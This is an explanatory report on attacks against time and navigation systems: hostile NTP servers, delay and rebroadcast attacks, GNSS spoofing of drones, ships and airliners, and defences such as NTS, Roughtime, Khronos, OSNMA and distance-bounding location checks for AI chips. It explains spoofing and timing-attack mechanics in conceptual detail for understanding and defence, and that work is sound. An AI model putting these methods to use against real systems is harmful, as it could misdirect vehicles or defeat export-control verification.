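DNSSEC, a system of signatures for DNS records, would have stopped the attack. But none of the 30 DNS servers responsible for pool.ntp.org supported it, and the researchers found only one time service with a signed domain. Even that service's users would mostly have been unprotected, because only 19% to 29% of the web users the researchers sampled, depending on the region, had a DNS service that checked signatures.

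Perry and colleagues studied a third possibility, in which the client reaches the right servers but some of them are hostile. The NTP pool consists of thousands of time servers run by volunteers. Most major Linux distributions use it by default, as do many routers, security cameras and household appliances.

The researchers queried nearly every server in the pool eight times an hour for several months to learn which source it was following. A few sources were very influential. For 52% of the servers in Germany, more than half of the known sources were among the 20 most popular. Across Europe, 50 sources made up more than half of the known sources for about 40% of 2,810 servers. An attacker who controlled those sources could therefore pass a false time through these servers to clients that never contacted the sources themselves.

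The pool's monitor removes a server when its time is more than three seconds off, which limits the damage but doesn't end it immediately. When the researchers withdrew their own servers from the pool, around 20% or more of the clients in every region kept using them for hours. Perry and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack could shift many clocks by hours but probably not by days.

Joining the pool as a volunteer is easier and puts no such limit on the shift. The researchers registered dozens of servers without difficulty. They estimate that in places such as Britain and Canada, a few dozen new hostile servers could make up most of those the pool assigns to a client. The monitor offers little protection because it can only check the time sent to it. In these experiments, the servers sent the wrong time only to the researchers' own test clients, and everyone else, including the monitor,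 received the correct time.

### How clients respond to false time

A false reply does no harm unless the client accepts it. In 2025, Konjerla and colleagues tested eight time programs in a report from SIDN Labs, the research arm of the organisation that runs the Dutch .nl domain. Each program first received the correct time from three servers, which then all switched to a false time that was off by between 15 minutes and two years.

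The default time programs on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu all accepted false time. The researchers shifted the macOS and Ubuntu clocks by every amount they tried. A two-year jump took two hours on macOS and 13 minutes on Ubuntu. Windows accepted a shift of 15 minutes but refused shifts of a month or more, which fits its documented limit of two weeks. In a further test, it accepted a one-week jump after 36 hours.

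All three use a simplified version of NTP designed for devices that don't need much accuracy. Under the full protocol, clients should compare several servers and refuse any correction larger than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). The five full NTP programs in the test never accepted the false time, although one crashed.

The full programs did well, but it is hard to say exactly what protected them. The 1,000-second rule explains why they rejected shifts of a month or a year, but not why they rejected one of 15 minutes (900 seconds). Comparing servers shouldn't have helped either, since all three were false. Konjerla and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mahlous, who intercepted traffic to four of these programs and shifted their clocks by multiples of 1,000 seconds. So the full programs are much safer than the defaults but not immune.

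An attacker can also try to stop a client from requesting the time, so that its clock drifts. NTP lets an overloaded server send clients a message to make fewer requests or stop, and an attacker can forge this message. Three of the five full programs ignored these messages, which protects the clock but violates the protocol.

Apple told the researchers that it didn't consider its program's behaviour a vulnerability. Ubuntu had already decided to replace its default with Chrony, one of the full programs, from October 2025. The drawback is that Chrony sent about 11 times as many requests in the tests and 25 times as much data.

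Windows computers in a company network normally get the time from an internal server, which gets it from a central one. Only the central server uses an outside source. If it accepts a false time, every computer below it may do the same, and comparing their clocks would not reveal the error.

### Network Time Security

The most direct defence against forged messages is to authenticate them. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, specifies how to do this for NTP. In Network Time Security (NTS), the client and server set up secret keys over TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and then use those keys to authenticate each NTP exchange. If someone between them changes $T_2$ or $T_3$, the reply fails authentication and the client discards it.

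This stops the forgery of 2016, but it doesn't prove that the reply is true or arrived promptly. A hostile volunteer can run NTS and authenticate a false time. Someone can also delay a genuine reply for a second, and it will still pass the check because its contents haven't changed.

NTS should also help against redirection, because an attacker's server would normally lack a certificate for the name the client wanted. But Konjerla and colleagues count redirection through DNS among the attacks that NTS doesn't prevent, and note that the volunteer pool doesn't support NTS.

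NTS also has a circular dependency, because a client needs the current date to check a TLS certificate, but a client that has just started may be using NTS to get the date. DNSSEC has the same problem because its signatures expire too. SIDN's *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable* warns that weaknesses in NTP carry over to DNSSEC, which would otherwise have protected the client's search for a time server. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, lists the first certificate check and delay attacks among the security considerations for NTS.

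*Network Time Protocol Version 5* (Lichvar and Mizrahi, 2025) keeps only the simple exchange between client and server and drops several older modes to make NTP more robust. The new version won't settle these questions soon, because the IETF's latest revision, from July 2026, is still a draft.

### Roughtime

Roughtime is for clients that have no idea what time it is and don't want to trust a single server. As Ladd and Dansarie (2026) describe it in *Roughtime*, the client starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys. It can use these keys without checking an expiry date, which would require already knowing the time.

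The client sends a random number, and the server returns a signed message that depends on that number and contains the time and a margin of error. The server can't have signed the reply before receiving the number, so an attacker can't pass off an old reply as new. An attacker can still delay a fresh reply, but the client can measure how long it waited, which limits how old the reply can be.

The client checks one server against another by building each request from the previous reply. Suppose server A signs 14:00 and the client uses that reply to make its request to server B. If server B then signs 13:00, at least one of the times must be wrong, because B's reply provably came after A's. Anyone can verify this from the messages. With several more servers, the client can usually tell which one is wrong, unless enough of them collude.

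Unlike NTS, Roughtime provides evidence against a server that authenticates a false time. It is less precise than NTP because it aims only to get a clock within a few seconds of the correct time, but that would be enough for a night tariff or a certificate. The evidence comes after a server has given a false time, and somebody has to act on it. Ladd and Dansarie leave open who would maintain the list of trusted servers and judge complaints, though they suggest that an online forum might serve as a simple court.

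Roughtime is not yet an established standard. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved it for publication as an experimental specification, and IANA (2026), which keeps the internet's technical registries, logged the decision on 27 March 2026. In September, the IETF's page for *Roughtime* (2026) still used the draft's name. The specification is experimental because nobody yet has much experience of running the lists and handling the complaints.

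### Chronos and Khronos

Another defense against false servers is to query so many that an attacker is unlikely to control enough of them to shift the clock. Deutsch, Rozen-Schiff and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name Chronos, which is unrelated to the program Chrony. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Khronos.

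A Khronos client keeps a list of several hundred servers. At each check, it picks about 15 at random and asks each for the time. It discards the lowest and highest thirds of the answers, then averages the rest if they agree closely enough with each other and with the client's expected time. Otherwise it draws a new sample. After three failed attempts, it asks every server on its list and again averages the middle third.

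Suppose nine of 15 servers give false answers. The client discards the five lowest and the five highest answers, which leaves five. If any of these is true, the others must be close to it to pass the agreement test. If none is true, all six true answers were discarded. At most five of them can be at one end, so there is at least one at each end, and the remaining false answers lie between two true ones. In both cases the average of the remaining answers is close to the real time. The argument holds only if more than a third of the sampled answers are true.

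If an attacker runs a seventh of 500 servers, the chance that at least ten of them are in a random sample of 15 is about three in a million. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues calculate that this attacker would need more than 20 years, on average, to move a client's clock by a tenth of a second. Because the sample is random, the attacker also can't work out which servers to take over next.

Ordinary NTP normally sets the clock while Khronos monitors it, and Khronos takes over if their times differ by more than a threshold (30 milliseconds by default). This keeps NTP's precision and lets Khronos check less often, which reduces the load on volunteers' servers. Perry and colleagues had estimated that if everyone adopted Chronos with its original way of choosing servers, the smallest volunteer-run servers would face 200 to 300 times their usual load.

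The guarantee holds only if the list itself is sound. The original Chronos built its list by looking up addresses in DNS every hour for a day. Jeitner and colleagues calculated that one false DNS answer in the first half of that day could give an attacker more than two thirds of the list. Each lookup gave the attacker another chance, so Chronos was easier to defeat at start-up than ordinary NTP, although it was supposed to resist an attacker for 20 years.

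Khronos still uses DNS, but administrators can also choose servers by hand. Its security analysis excludes an attacker who can influence all or most of the servers. Perry and colleagues propose having people vet the list and admit only stratum 1 servers that belong to reputable organisations. Stratum 1 servers don't get their time from other servers in the pool, so one false server couldn't mislead the rest. The researchers estimate that if a seventh of 200 vetted servers were hostile, shifting a clock by 1.1 seconds would take 26 years on average.

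Khronos also protects against some delay attacks, because an attacker would have to delay messages to a large share of servers around the world. But an attacker next to the client, for example on the warehouse's only internet connection, can delay all of them at once. Khronos also doesn't help a company that gets its time from a single server of its own. In general, the number of false clocks a group can tolerate depends on how many clocks it has and what those clocks have in common.

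### Delay that no signature reveals

Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, asked whether any protocol can rule out an undetected delay. They began with one-way systems, in which a master station broadcasts the time and a receiver sets its clock by it. If an attacker holds up the signal by $\tau$, the receiver's estimate of its clock offset becomes

$$\Delta\hat{t} \approx \Delta t - \tau$$

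where $\Delta t$ is the true offset. The receiver can calculate only the left side. If a signal arrives five milliseconds later than expected, the receiver's clock may be five milliseconds fast or somebody may have held up the signal for five milliseconds, and the signal alone can't show which. No one-way system can therefore be secure against delay without further assumptions. Encryption and signatures don't change this because the delayed signal is genuine.

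To make the attack harder, a receiver can check for a sudden rise in signal strength, measure which direction the signal comes from, or compare its time with that of other receivers. Narula and Humphreys argue that a sufficiently capable attacker can get around each of these defences. For example, delaying the signal to every receiver by the same amount creates a common-mode error, so the receivers still agree with each other.

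Two-way systems can do better because they can measure the round trip. Narula and Humphreys assume that the master starts the exchange and that the system has an alert limit $L$, the clock error that it must not reach without raising an alarm. They prove that three conditions are necessary:

1. Both stations must send signals that nobody can predict, so that an attacker can't produce a valid one in advance.
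2. The signals must already travel by the fastest possible route, to within $L$, in both directions.
3. The master must know how long the round trip should take and be able to measure it, again to within $L$. This includes any time the signal spends inside the two stations.

The proof depends on whether an attacker can hide a delay in one direction by making the signal in the other direction arrive equally early. The first condition prevents them from sending a valid signal before the real one exists, and the second prevents them from sending it by a faster route. Any delay they add therefore lengthens the round trip, and the third condition ensures that the master can detect the increase. Narula and Humphreys also prove that somewhat stricter versions of these conditions make the system secure, provided that the cryptography holds and nothing travels faster than light.

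An attacker can still shift a clock that measures the round trip. Engineers have proposed the Precision Time Protocol, a two-way system, for equipment whose clocks must agree to within a millionth of a second, such as the instruments that monitor power grids. The protocol relies on the outward and return trips taking equally long, so an attacker who slows only one of them causes the same kind of error as in the warehouse example. Narula and Humphreys show that the protocol doesn't meet one of their conditions and propose a change to fix it.

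NTP over the public internet can't meet the third condition very precisely either, because travel times vary with routes and traffic. How much this matters depends on $L$. A power grid may not tolerate a millisecond's error, but a minute's error would hardly affect the cold store. If the store's NTP client accepts only authenticated replies from an honest server, and discards any with a round trip of more than a second, no delay can shift the calculated offset by more than half a second. An attacker could still block every reply and let the clock drift, but the missing replies would be noticeable.

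Many stratum 1 servers get the time from satellite navigation. An ordinary receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so it cannot measure the signal's delay by timing a round trip.

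## How are satellite positions falsified, and what protects them?

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal, and the receiver records when the signal arrives. Radio travels at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. But most receivers have cheap clocks, and a clock error of a millionth of a second makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

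Receivers solve this by treating their own clock error as one more unknown. For satellite $i$, the receiver measures

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - x \rVert + c\,b$$

where $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. Engineers call $\rho_i$ a pseudorange because it mixes the distance with the clock error. As Felux, Lenders and colleagues explain in *Navigating Turbulence* (2025), this leaves four unknowns, namely three coordinates and the clock offset, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The same calculation gives it the correct time, which is why a time server can use satellites as its clock.

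### Position and time from the same delays

Suppose a lorry is on a straight road 600 km long, with a radio beacon at each end. It is 200 km from the first beacon and its clock is 0.1 milliseconds fast, a time in which radio travels 30 km. There are only two unknowns here, so two signals are enough:

$$x = \frac{600 + \rho_1 - \rho_2}{2}, \qquad c\,b = \frac{\rho_1 + \rho_2 - 600}{2}$$

| | Genuine signals | Both 0.1 ms late | Only the first 0.1 ms late |
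|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho_1$ | 230 km | 260 km | 260 km |
| $\rho_2$ | 430 km | 460 km | 430 km |
| Calculated position | 200 km | 200 km | 215 km |
| Calculated clock error | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.15 ms |

Delaying both signals equally makes the receiver's time wrong but leaves its position right, while delaying them unequally makes the time and position wrong. The receiver can't detect either kind of delay, because almost any pair of arrival times corresponds to some position and clock error.

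A receiver with more satellite signals than unknowns can check them by leaving out one satellite at a time and seeing whether the rest agree. According to Felux and colleagues, detecting a faulty satellite and excluding it takes at least six satellites. Engineers designed this check for a satellite that fails by itself. Someone who imitates the whole set of satellites can deliberately create a common-mode error, in which all the false signals agree on one false position and the check passes.

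### Why imitation is possible

Satellite signals are fainter than the receiver's own background noise when they reach the ground. A receiver can still find them because each satellite repeats a known code, which the receiver matches against its own copy. The civil codes are public so that manufacturers can build receivers, but this also lets anyone imitate them. A transmitter on the ground is far closer than a satellite, so its signal can easily be stronger at the receiver. Felux and colleagues give power and line of sight as the only basic limits on an attacker. For an aircraft at cruising height, line of sight can reach about 300 miles.

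Military GPS prevents imitation by encrypting its signals with secret keys. This would not work for civilian GPS, because a key shared with billions of users would not stay secret.

An accident at a navigation conference in Portland, Oregon, in 2017 showed how readily ordinary receivers accept fake satellite signals. According to Argo, Nardin and colleagues in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), somebody had not properly shut off the output of a signal simulator, and many phones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time.

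### Machines that steer by coordinates

A false position does the most direct harm to machines whose goal is a coordinate, such as most small drones. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home.

A drone that holds its position compares the reading with the goal and flies so as to close the gap. If $g$ is the goal and the reading is the true position $x$ plus an error $e$, the drone comes to rest when $x + e = g$, which means that

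$$x = g - e$$

If the drone's task is to hover over a field and its position reading is 100 metres too far east, it will settle 100 metres west of the field, and its log will show it exactly on target. A better autopilot would only bring it closer to that wrong position. The warehouse's lorry is less exposed because its driver still follows the road, though a false position can make the agent cool the dock too early or too late.

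Permissions shift in the same way. If a drone may fly only inside a fixed boundary, an error in its position reading moves the area where it can actually fly by the same distance in the opposite direction. Any rule that depends on a machine's own report of its location has this weakness, including proposed rules about where AI chips may operate.

In 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a hovering helicopter drone in an arranged trial, and the drone descended until a safety pilot took over. The following year, the team sent false signals to a large yacht in the Mediterranean. The crew corrected a drift that existed only on their instruments, which took the yacht off its real course. Bhatti and Humphreys described this work in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017). Argo and colleagues describe a later experiment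 in which a driver following directions on a phone ended up as much as 1 km from the intended destination without noticing.

Each of these trials involved a person who might have looked out of the window, but only the safety pilot intervened. Felux and colleagues expect interference to have its greatest and most direct effect where no human is in the loop.

### What airliners reveal about spoofing

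Most of the public evidence about current spoofing comes from aircraft that were not the intended targets. Airliners broadcast their position twice a second through a system called ADS-B, and a network of volunteers and institutions records the messages. Felux and colleagues note that most aircraft take the broadcast position from GPS alone. A false reading can therefore appear in the broadcast even when the aircraft's own navigation has rejected it.

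In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues searched these broadcasts for impossible movements. An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h, so if its reported position jumps to another region within seconds, the new position must be false. The Stanford researchers estimated each aircraft's real route from its positions before and after the false reports, then examined the path it had appeared to follow.

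These paths are often circles. On 1 March 2025 the researchers found six separate spoofing patterns in Myanmar, with diameters between 60 metres (less than the length of an Airbus A350) and 400 metres.

| Area | Diameter of the false track | Apparent speed | Suggested target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2 to 11 km | About 200 km/h near Smolensk | Cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones |
| India–Pakistan border | 300 to 380 m | About 110 km/h | Small military drones |
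| Myanmar | 60 to 400 m | About 70 km/h on the largest circle | Small commercial drones |

Lo and colleagues infer from the size and speed of the tracks that the targets were drones. The Shahed-136, an attack drone, cruises at 185 km/h, close to the apparent speed near Smolensk. In Myanmar, forces opposed to the military government tend to fly small commercial drones. Both inferences are plausible, and they would mean that the civil aircraft were affected unintentionally. But Lo and colleagues did not observe a drone receiving the false signals. The paper also gives the Smolensk speed in one place as 200 knots (370 km/h), which would still be too slow for an airliner in cruise but would not match the Shahed.

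Some false tracks are only partly circular. One over the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, where regular spoofing began in November 2024, follows three quarters of a circle and then a straight line. Lo and colleagues suggest that it may imitate an aircraft on its final approach to an airport.

Felux and colleagues used flights near Kaliningrad to estimate where the false signals came from. If there is one transmitter on the ground, aircraft at similar heights should lose their true position at a similar distance from it. The researchers fitted a circle to 284 last true positions and got a radius of about 220 km, with the centre in Kaliningrad.

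The method can miss spoofing because it needs aircraft in the air and receivers on the ground, and airlines avoid the places where fighting is worst. The false tracks near the India–Pakistan border seemed to vanish in late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries. Lo and colleagues think the spoofing probably continued, but with no airliners nearby to reveal it. ADS-B also uses only one of several GPS signals. The tracker run by Felux and colleagues keeps only false locations that several aircraft report, so it can't detect an attack that targets one aircraft and slowly draws it off course.

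### Counting flights and ships

Widespread spoofing of civil flights began in autumn 2023. Felux and colleagues detected between 1,000 and 1,500 affected flights a day from about May 2024, and fewer than 500 a day from around September. They attribute the drop mainly to less spoofing in the Middle East and over the Black Sea, where air traffic is dense. One transmitter in the Middle East ran almost all day during the summer but only for short periods later. The number of affected flights therefore depends as much on how many aircraft are flying nearby as on how much spoofing there is.

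IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of GPS spoofing were 193% higher. It gave no absolute numbers, and some of the increase in spoofing reports reflects how rare spoofing was for most of 2023. In data recorded in flight, which don't depend on anyone filing a report, losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to IATA figures published by AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

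EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes a ranked list of the blocks of airspace affected by interference. On 25 November 2026, it listed 43 blocks for the previous seven days and 49 for the previous 30, including Warsaw, Helsinki, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. EASA compiles the list from ADS-B broadcasts and cross-checks it against reports from crews. Reports alone would miss some jamming because EASA lets airlines leave out cases that had no effect on safety, though it asks them to report all spoofing.

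Even so, many cases of spoofing probably go unreported. Simon Innocent, a manager at the avionics company Honeywell, told Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. Honeywell sells protection against spoofing, so it has an interest in a high estimate. That estimate would mean 300,000 events a year, or about 820 a day, which is between the summer and autumn levels that Felux and colleagues detected. Their count was worldwide and EASA's reports are European, so the comparison supports only the order of magnitude.

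Ships broadcast their positions too, through a system called AIS. Windward, a maritime data company, uses these broadcasts to count the ships affected by interference. Its *Middle East on the Precipice* reports an average of 972 a day in the Gulf between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula from 15 to 18 June 2025. Within 24 hours of the United States' attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, interference affected nearly 1,100 ships. By 7 March the number had passed 1,650, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*.

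Windward counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported nearly 978,000 separate events, 98% of them in the Gulf. It also reported "more than 1,100 vessels" affected in the Gulf that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with its own count of 1,650 on a single day, so the daily counts are safer to use.

Windward calls all of these cases jamming, but many look more like spoofing, because the ships appeared to be on land and a jammed receiver usually has no position to report. In May 2026, for example, Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) described about 120 ships that seemed to be an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi. Their broadcasts gave speeds of nearly 50 knots, but their positions did not change. AIS data can't always show whether a ship's receiver was spoofed, because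 a crew can also falsify its own broadcast while the receiver works normally.

UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that spoofed ships rebroadcast their wrong positions through AIS, and other crews then see those positions on their charts. An experienced crew may be able to get one ship through the strait by eye, but this is much harder when many ships around it appear in false positions on the chart.

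### Galileo's signed messages

Galileo, the European satellite system, lets civilian receivers check where their navigation data came from through a service called OSNMA, which became operational on 24 July 2025. The check relies on timing, so receivers don't need to share a secret with the system. A satellite sends its data with a short tag calculated from a secret key, and the system publishes the key a little later. The receiver has already stored the data and the tag, so it can use the key to check them. A forger learns the key at the same moment, which is too late to forge a tag for that data.

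This works only if the receiver's clock is already roughly correct. If the clock is far enough behind, a forger can use a key that is already public, and the receiver will treat it as still secret. Network Time Security has a similar circular dependency.

The signal reaches nearly the whole world and is free to use. ESA, the European Space Agency, says that many receivers need only new software to process it. But Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) write in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* that the vast majority of autonomous vehicles on the road have older hardware that cannot process authenticated signals.

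Regulation has so far done the most to spread OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA. *OSNMA success stories and new support tools* (Catalano, 2026) put the tachograph market at about two million units in February 2026, compared with fewer than 20,000 for receivers that supply time to power grids, telephone networks and banks. Manufacturers had released more than 20 receiver models with OSNMA. Galileo has more than four billion users, so authentication covers a very small share of them.

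Catalano lists several reasons for OSNMA's slow adoption. Checking the tags uses energy, which matters in small battery-powered devices, and lengthens the wait for a first authenticated position. OSNMA also covers only Galileo's satellites. This prevents airliners from using it because, according to Felux and colleagues, the major manufacturers fit navigation equipment that relies on GPS alone. A panel of the UN's aviation agency has endorsed OSNMA for inclusion in its standards, and adoption on ships awaits a ruling from the UN's maritime agency. A planned extension would let Galileo authenticate GPS data too.

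A lorry on its way to the cold store could therefore have a tachograph that checks the satellites' signatures and a tracker that does not. The warehouse gets its reports from the tracker, so the signatures would not help the agent at the dock.

### Genuine signals in the wrong place

OSNMA lets a receiver recognise data that did not come from Galileo, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. In the range equation, the signed data supply the satellite's position $s_i$ and the time of sending. The pseudorange $\rho_i$ also depends on the signal's arrival time, which no signature covers.

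Rebroadcasting genuine signals exploits this gap. Suppose that somebody picks up the signals at a point $y$ and transmits them again, and that they travel a further distance $d$ to the victim's receiver. Every pseudorange then becomes

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - y \rVert + d + c\,b$$

This has the same form as the original equation, with $y$ in place of $x$ and a larger clock error. The receiver therefore computes that it is at $y$ and that its clock is fast by $b + d/c$. All the signatures are valid because nobody has altered the data.

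The extra clock error can reveal the tampering. If $d$ is 3 km, the receiver's clock appears to jump by 10 microseconds. A receiver with a steady enough clock can notice the jump, but one with a cheap clock will probably accept it as a correction.

Galileo is preparing a second service that authenticates the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes how satellites will encrypt the code in one of their signals so that a forger can't generate it in advance. Receivers will download encrypted excerpts of the code from the internet, unlock them with keys that OSNMA publishes later, and look for them in the signal. Internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites within 2026.

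This will make imitation much harder, but it can't rule out rebroadcasting, because cryptography doesn't reveal a delay, as Narula and Humphreys showed for one-way time signals.

### Signal and antenna checks

Other defences examine the radio signal itself rather than the data it carries. One is to watch for a sudden rise in power, but according to Aldeen and colleagues this works poorly in cities, because reflections from buildings make the power fluctuate and set off false alarms. A false signal carefully matched to the real one can also avoid causing a sudden rise.

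The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while those from a single transmitter all arrive from one place. A receiver with several antennas can measure the difference, but many vehicles lack this special hardware. Argo and colleagues list multiple antennas among the methods that ordinary smartphones can't support, along with full authentication of navigation messages from several satellite systems. But since 2016, Android phones have given apps access to some raw satellite measurements, which allow simpler checks.

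Aviation will need years to adopt such defences. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) reports that a standards group has only just begun to evaluate antennas with several elements. Another group is writing a standard for receivers that use more than one satellite system, and expects to consult on it in 2026 or 2027. The standard requires receivers to recover once they leave the area of interference, which some current equipment fails to do.

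Using several satellite systems at once gives limited protection because their signals are so alike. Felux and colleagues consider it straightforward to target more than one system. At a monitoring station in Gdynia, across the water from Kaliningrad, Lo and colleagues recorded jamming on two frequencies at once, which affected GPS, Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together. Groups of drones that compare their positions face a similar difficulty if one false signal reaches them all.

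### Inertial sensors and ground beacons

A better check uses an independent anchor, which is a reading of the same quantity obtained by a different physical method and unlikely to fail for the same reason. Inertial sensors come close to this ideal for position. They measure acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle, and a computer uses those measurements to track its movement from a known starting point. Radio signals can't alter the measurements.

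The weakness is drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error $a$, the error in position after time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

An acceleration error of one thousandth of a metre per second squared puts the position off by 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump to another region, like those in the Stanford data, much more easily than a false position that moves away from the true one at the same pace as the sensors' own drift.

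Many vehicles also use satellite readings to correct the drift. This makes the combined position more accurate in normal conditions, but a false satellite signal can then corrupt the reading meant to check it. Aldeen and colleagues cite FusionRipper, an attack that defeated the combined positioning used in production software for autonomous vehicles without triggering its internal checks.

Aldeen and colleagues propose checking a car's behaviour instead of its coordinates. They trained a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images together with text, to describe what a car is doing from its front camera, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If the model describes a right turn while the satellite track shows a left turn, the system raises an alarm. The researchers tested it on recordings from public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, adding false tracks after the recordings were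 made.

The trained model detected every false turn and every case in which a stationary car appeared to move. It was right 88% to 93% of the time when the reported position froze while the car drove on. Similar models without the special training did badly. Because the false tracks were added to recordings, the test doesn't show how a real receiver would behave under attack. The system isn't designed to catch a slow drift that leaves the apparent manoeuvres unchanged, which is also the hardest case to detect with inertial sensors.

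A reading from the ground can limit drift without satellites. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) advises crews near spoofed areas to check their position against non-satellite aids where they can, and to compare satellite time with another source. It also advises countries to keep their ground beacons running.

In 2024, interference that the Estonian government traced to Russia made the satellite-based approach to Tartu airport in Estonia unusable. Felux and colleagues recount that commercial flights stopped for weeks, until the airport could offer an approach that used distance-measuring beacons on the ground. Several European air navigation providers are now spending more on these older ground-based systems, which they might otherwise have phased out.

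## Can a distant verifier establish where a machine is?

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, so a licence may allow a chip to operate in Malaysia but not in China. The only people near the chip may have a reason to lie about where it is. Unlike airlines and lorry companies, which want their position readings to be true, the holder of a smuggled chip wants the verifier to receive a false one.

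Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares three ways to locate a chip. The chip could report its position from satellite signals, but these seldom reach inside a data centre and are easy to falsify. It could report which phone masts and wifi routers are nearby, but that relies on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an extra antenna. Or a distant server could time how long the chip takes to answer a message. This locates the chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 km, but IAPS prefers it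 because it is harder to fake.

### Timing an answer

The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and works out how long the round trip took.

As in Roughtime, the random number rules out an answer prepared in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. The landmark times the round trip on its own clock, so the chip's clock doesn't affect the measurement.

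Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km/s. If the chip is at a distance $d$, the round trip takes

$$t = \frac{2d}{v} + w$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal and $w$ is the time lost to everything else, such as signing, congestion and indirect cables. Since $w$ can't be negative,

$$d \leq \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 km away.

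Suppose a licence allows a chip to operate in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore requires an answer within 10 milliseconds.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible answer | With 20 ms of added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 23 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 46 ms |

The holder can add delay but can't shorten the travel time, so they can only make the chip look farther away. The chip in Shenzhen therefore fails the test whatever its holder does. The chip in Kuala Lumpur passes unless something slows its answer. An answer after 23 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,300 km of the landmark.

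A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. This affects how regulators should write the rule. If the rule is "not in China", a holder in Shenzhen can delay the chip's answer to a landmark in Hong Kong to hide that the chip is just across the border. If the chip must instead show that it is near a permitted site, delaying the answer doesn't help, but every permitted site then needs a landmark nearby.

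IAPS warns that private fibre lines can carry messages faster than the ordinary internet. A verifier that estimates distance from typical internet speeds could therefore underestimate how far away a chip is. For example, if ordinary traffic covers only two thirds of the distance that light in fibre could, the verifier would take an answer after 26 milliseconds to mean that the chip is 1,700 km away, when it could be 2,600 km away. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre still holds for these private lines. A verifier that wants a limit no technology can beat has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises a limit of 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

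All this assumes that the key stays inside the chip, that the landmarks are honest and that the chip is online.

### Why the key matters so much

Without a key, the method fails against adversaries who work together. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that, in the standard model of cryptography, nobody can securely verify a device's position if that position is its only credential. This holds even if some calculations are assumed to be too hard for the adversaries. The verifiers can't distinguish an honest device at the right place from several dishonest ones elsewhere, as Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues explain in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010).

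In a simplified case, two verifiers are 600 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a question, and both halves reach the midpoint after 1.5 milliseconds. A device that is really there answers at once, so both verifiers receive its answer 3 milliseconds after sending their halves.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but two accomplices are between the verifiers, one 200 km from each. Each accomplice receives the nearer verifier's half of the question after 1 millisecond and sends a copy to the other, which takes another millisecond. Both then know the whole question, and their answers reach the verifiers after 3 milliseconds, exactly when the honest device's would have.

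A verifier can send part of its question as an unknown quantum state, which nobody can copy. Buhrman and colleagues proved that accomplices can still break any such scheme if they share enough entanglement, a link between quantum systems that they set up in advance. Accomplices who share no entanglement can't, and the known attacks need a great deal of it, so quantum schemes may still be secure in practice. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) reports an experiment that verified a device's position to within 74 metres, with a verifier about a kilometre away on either side.

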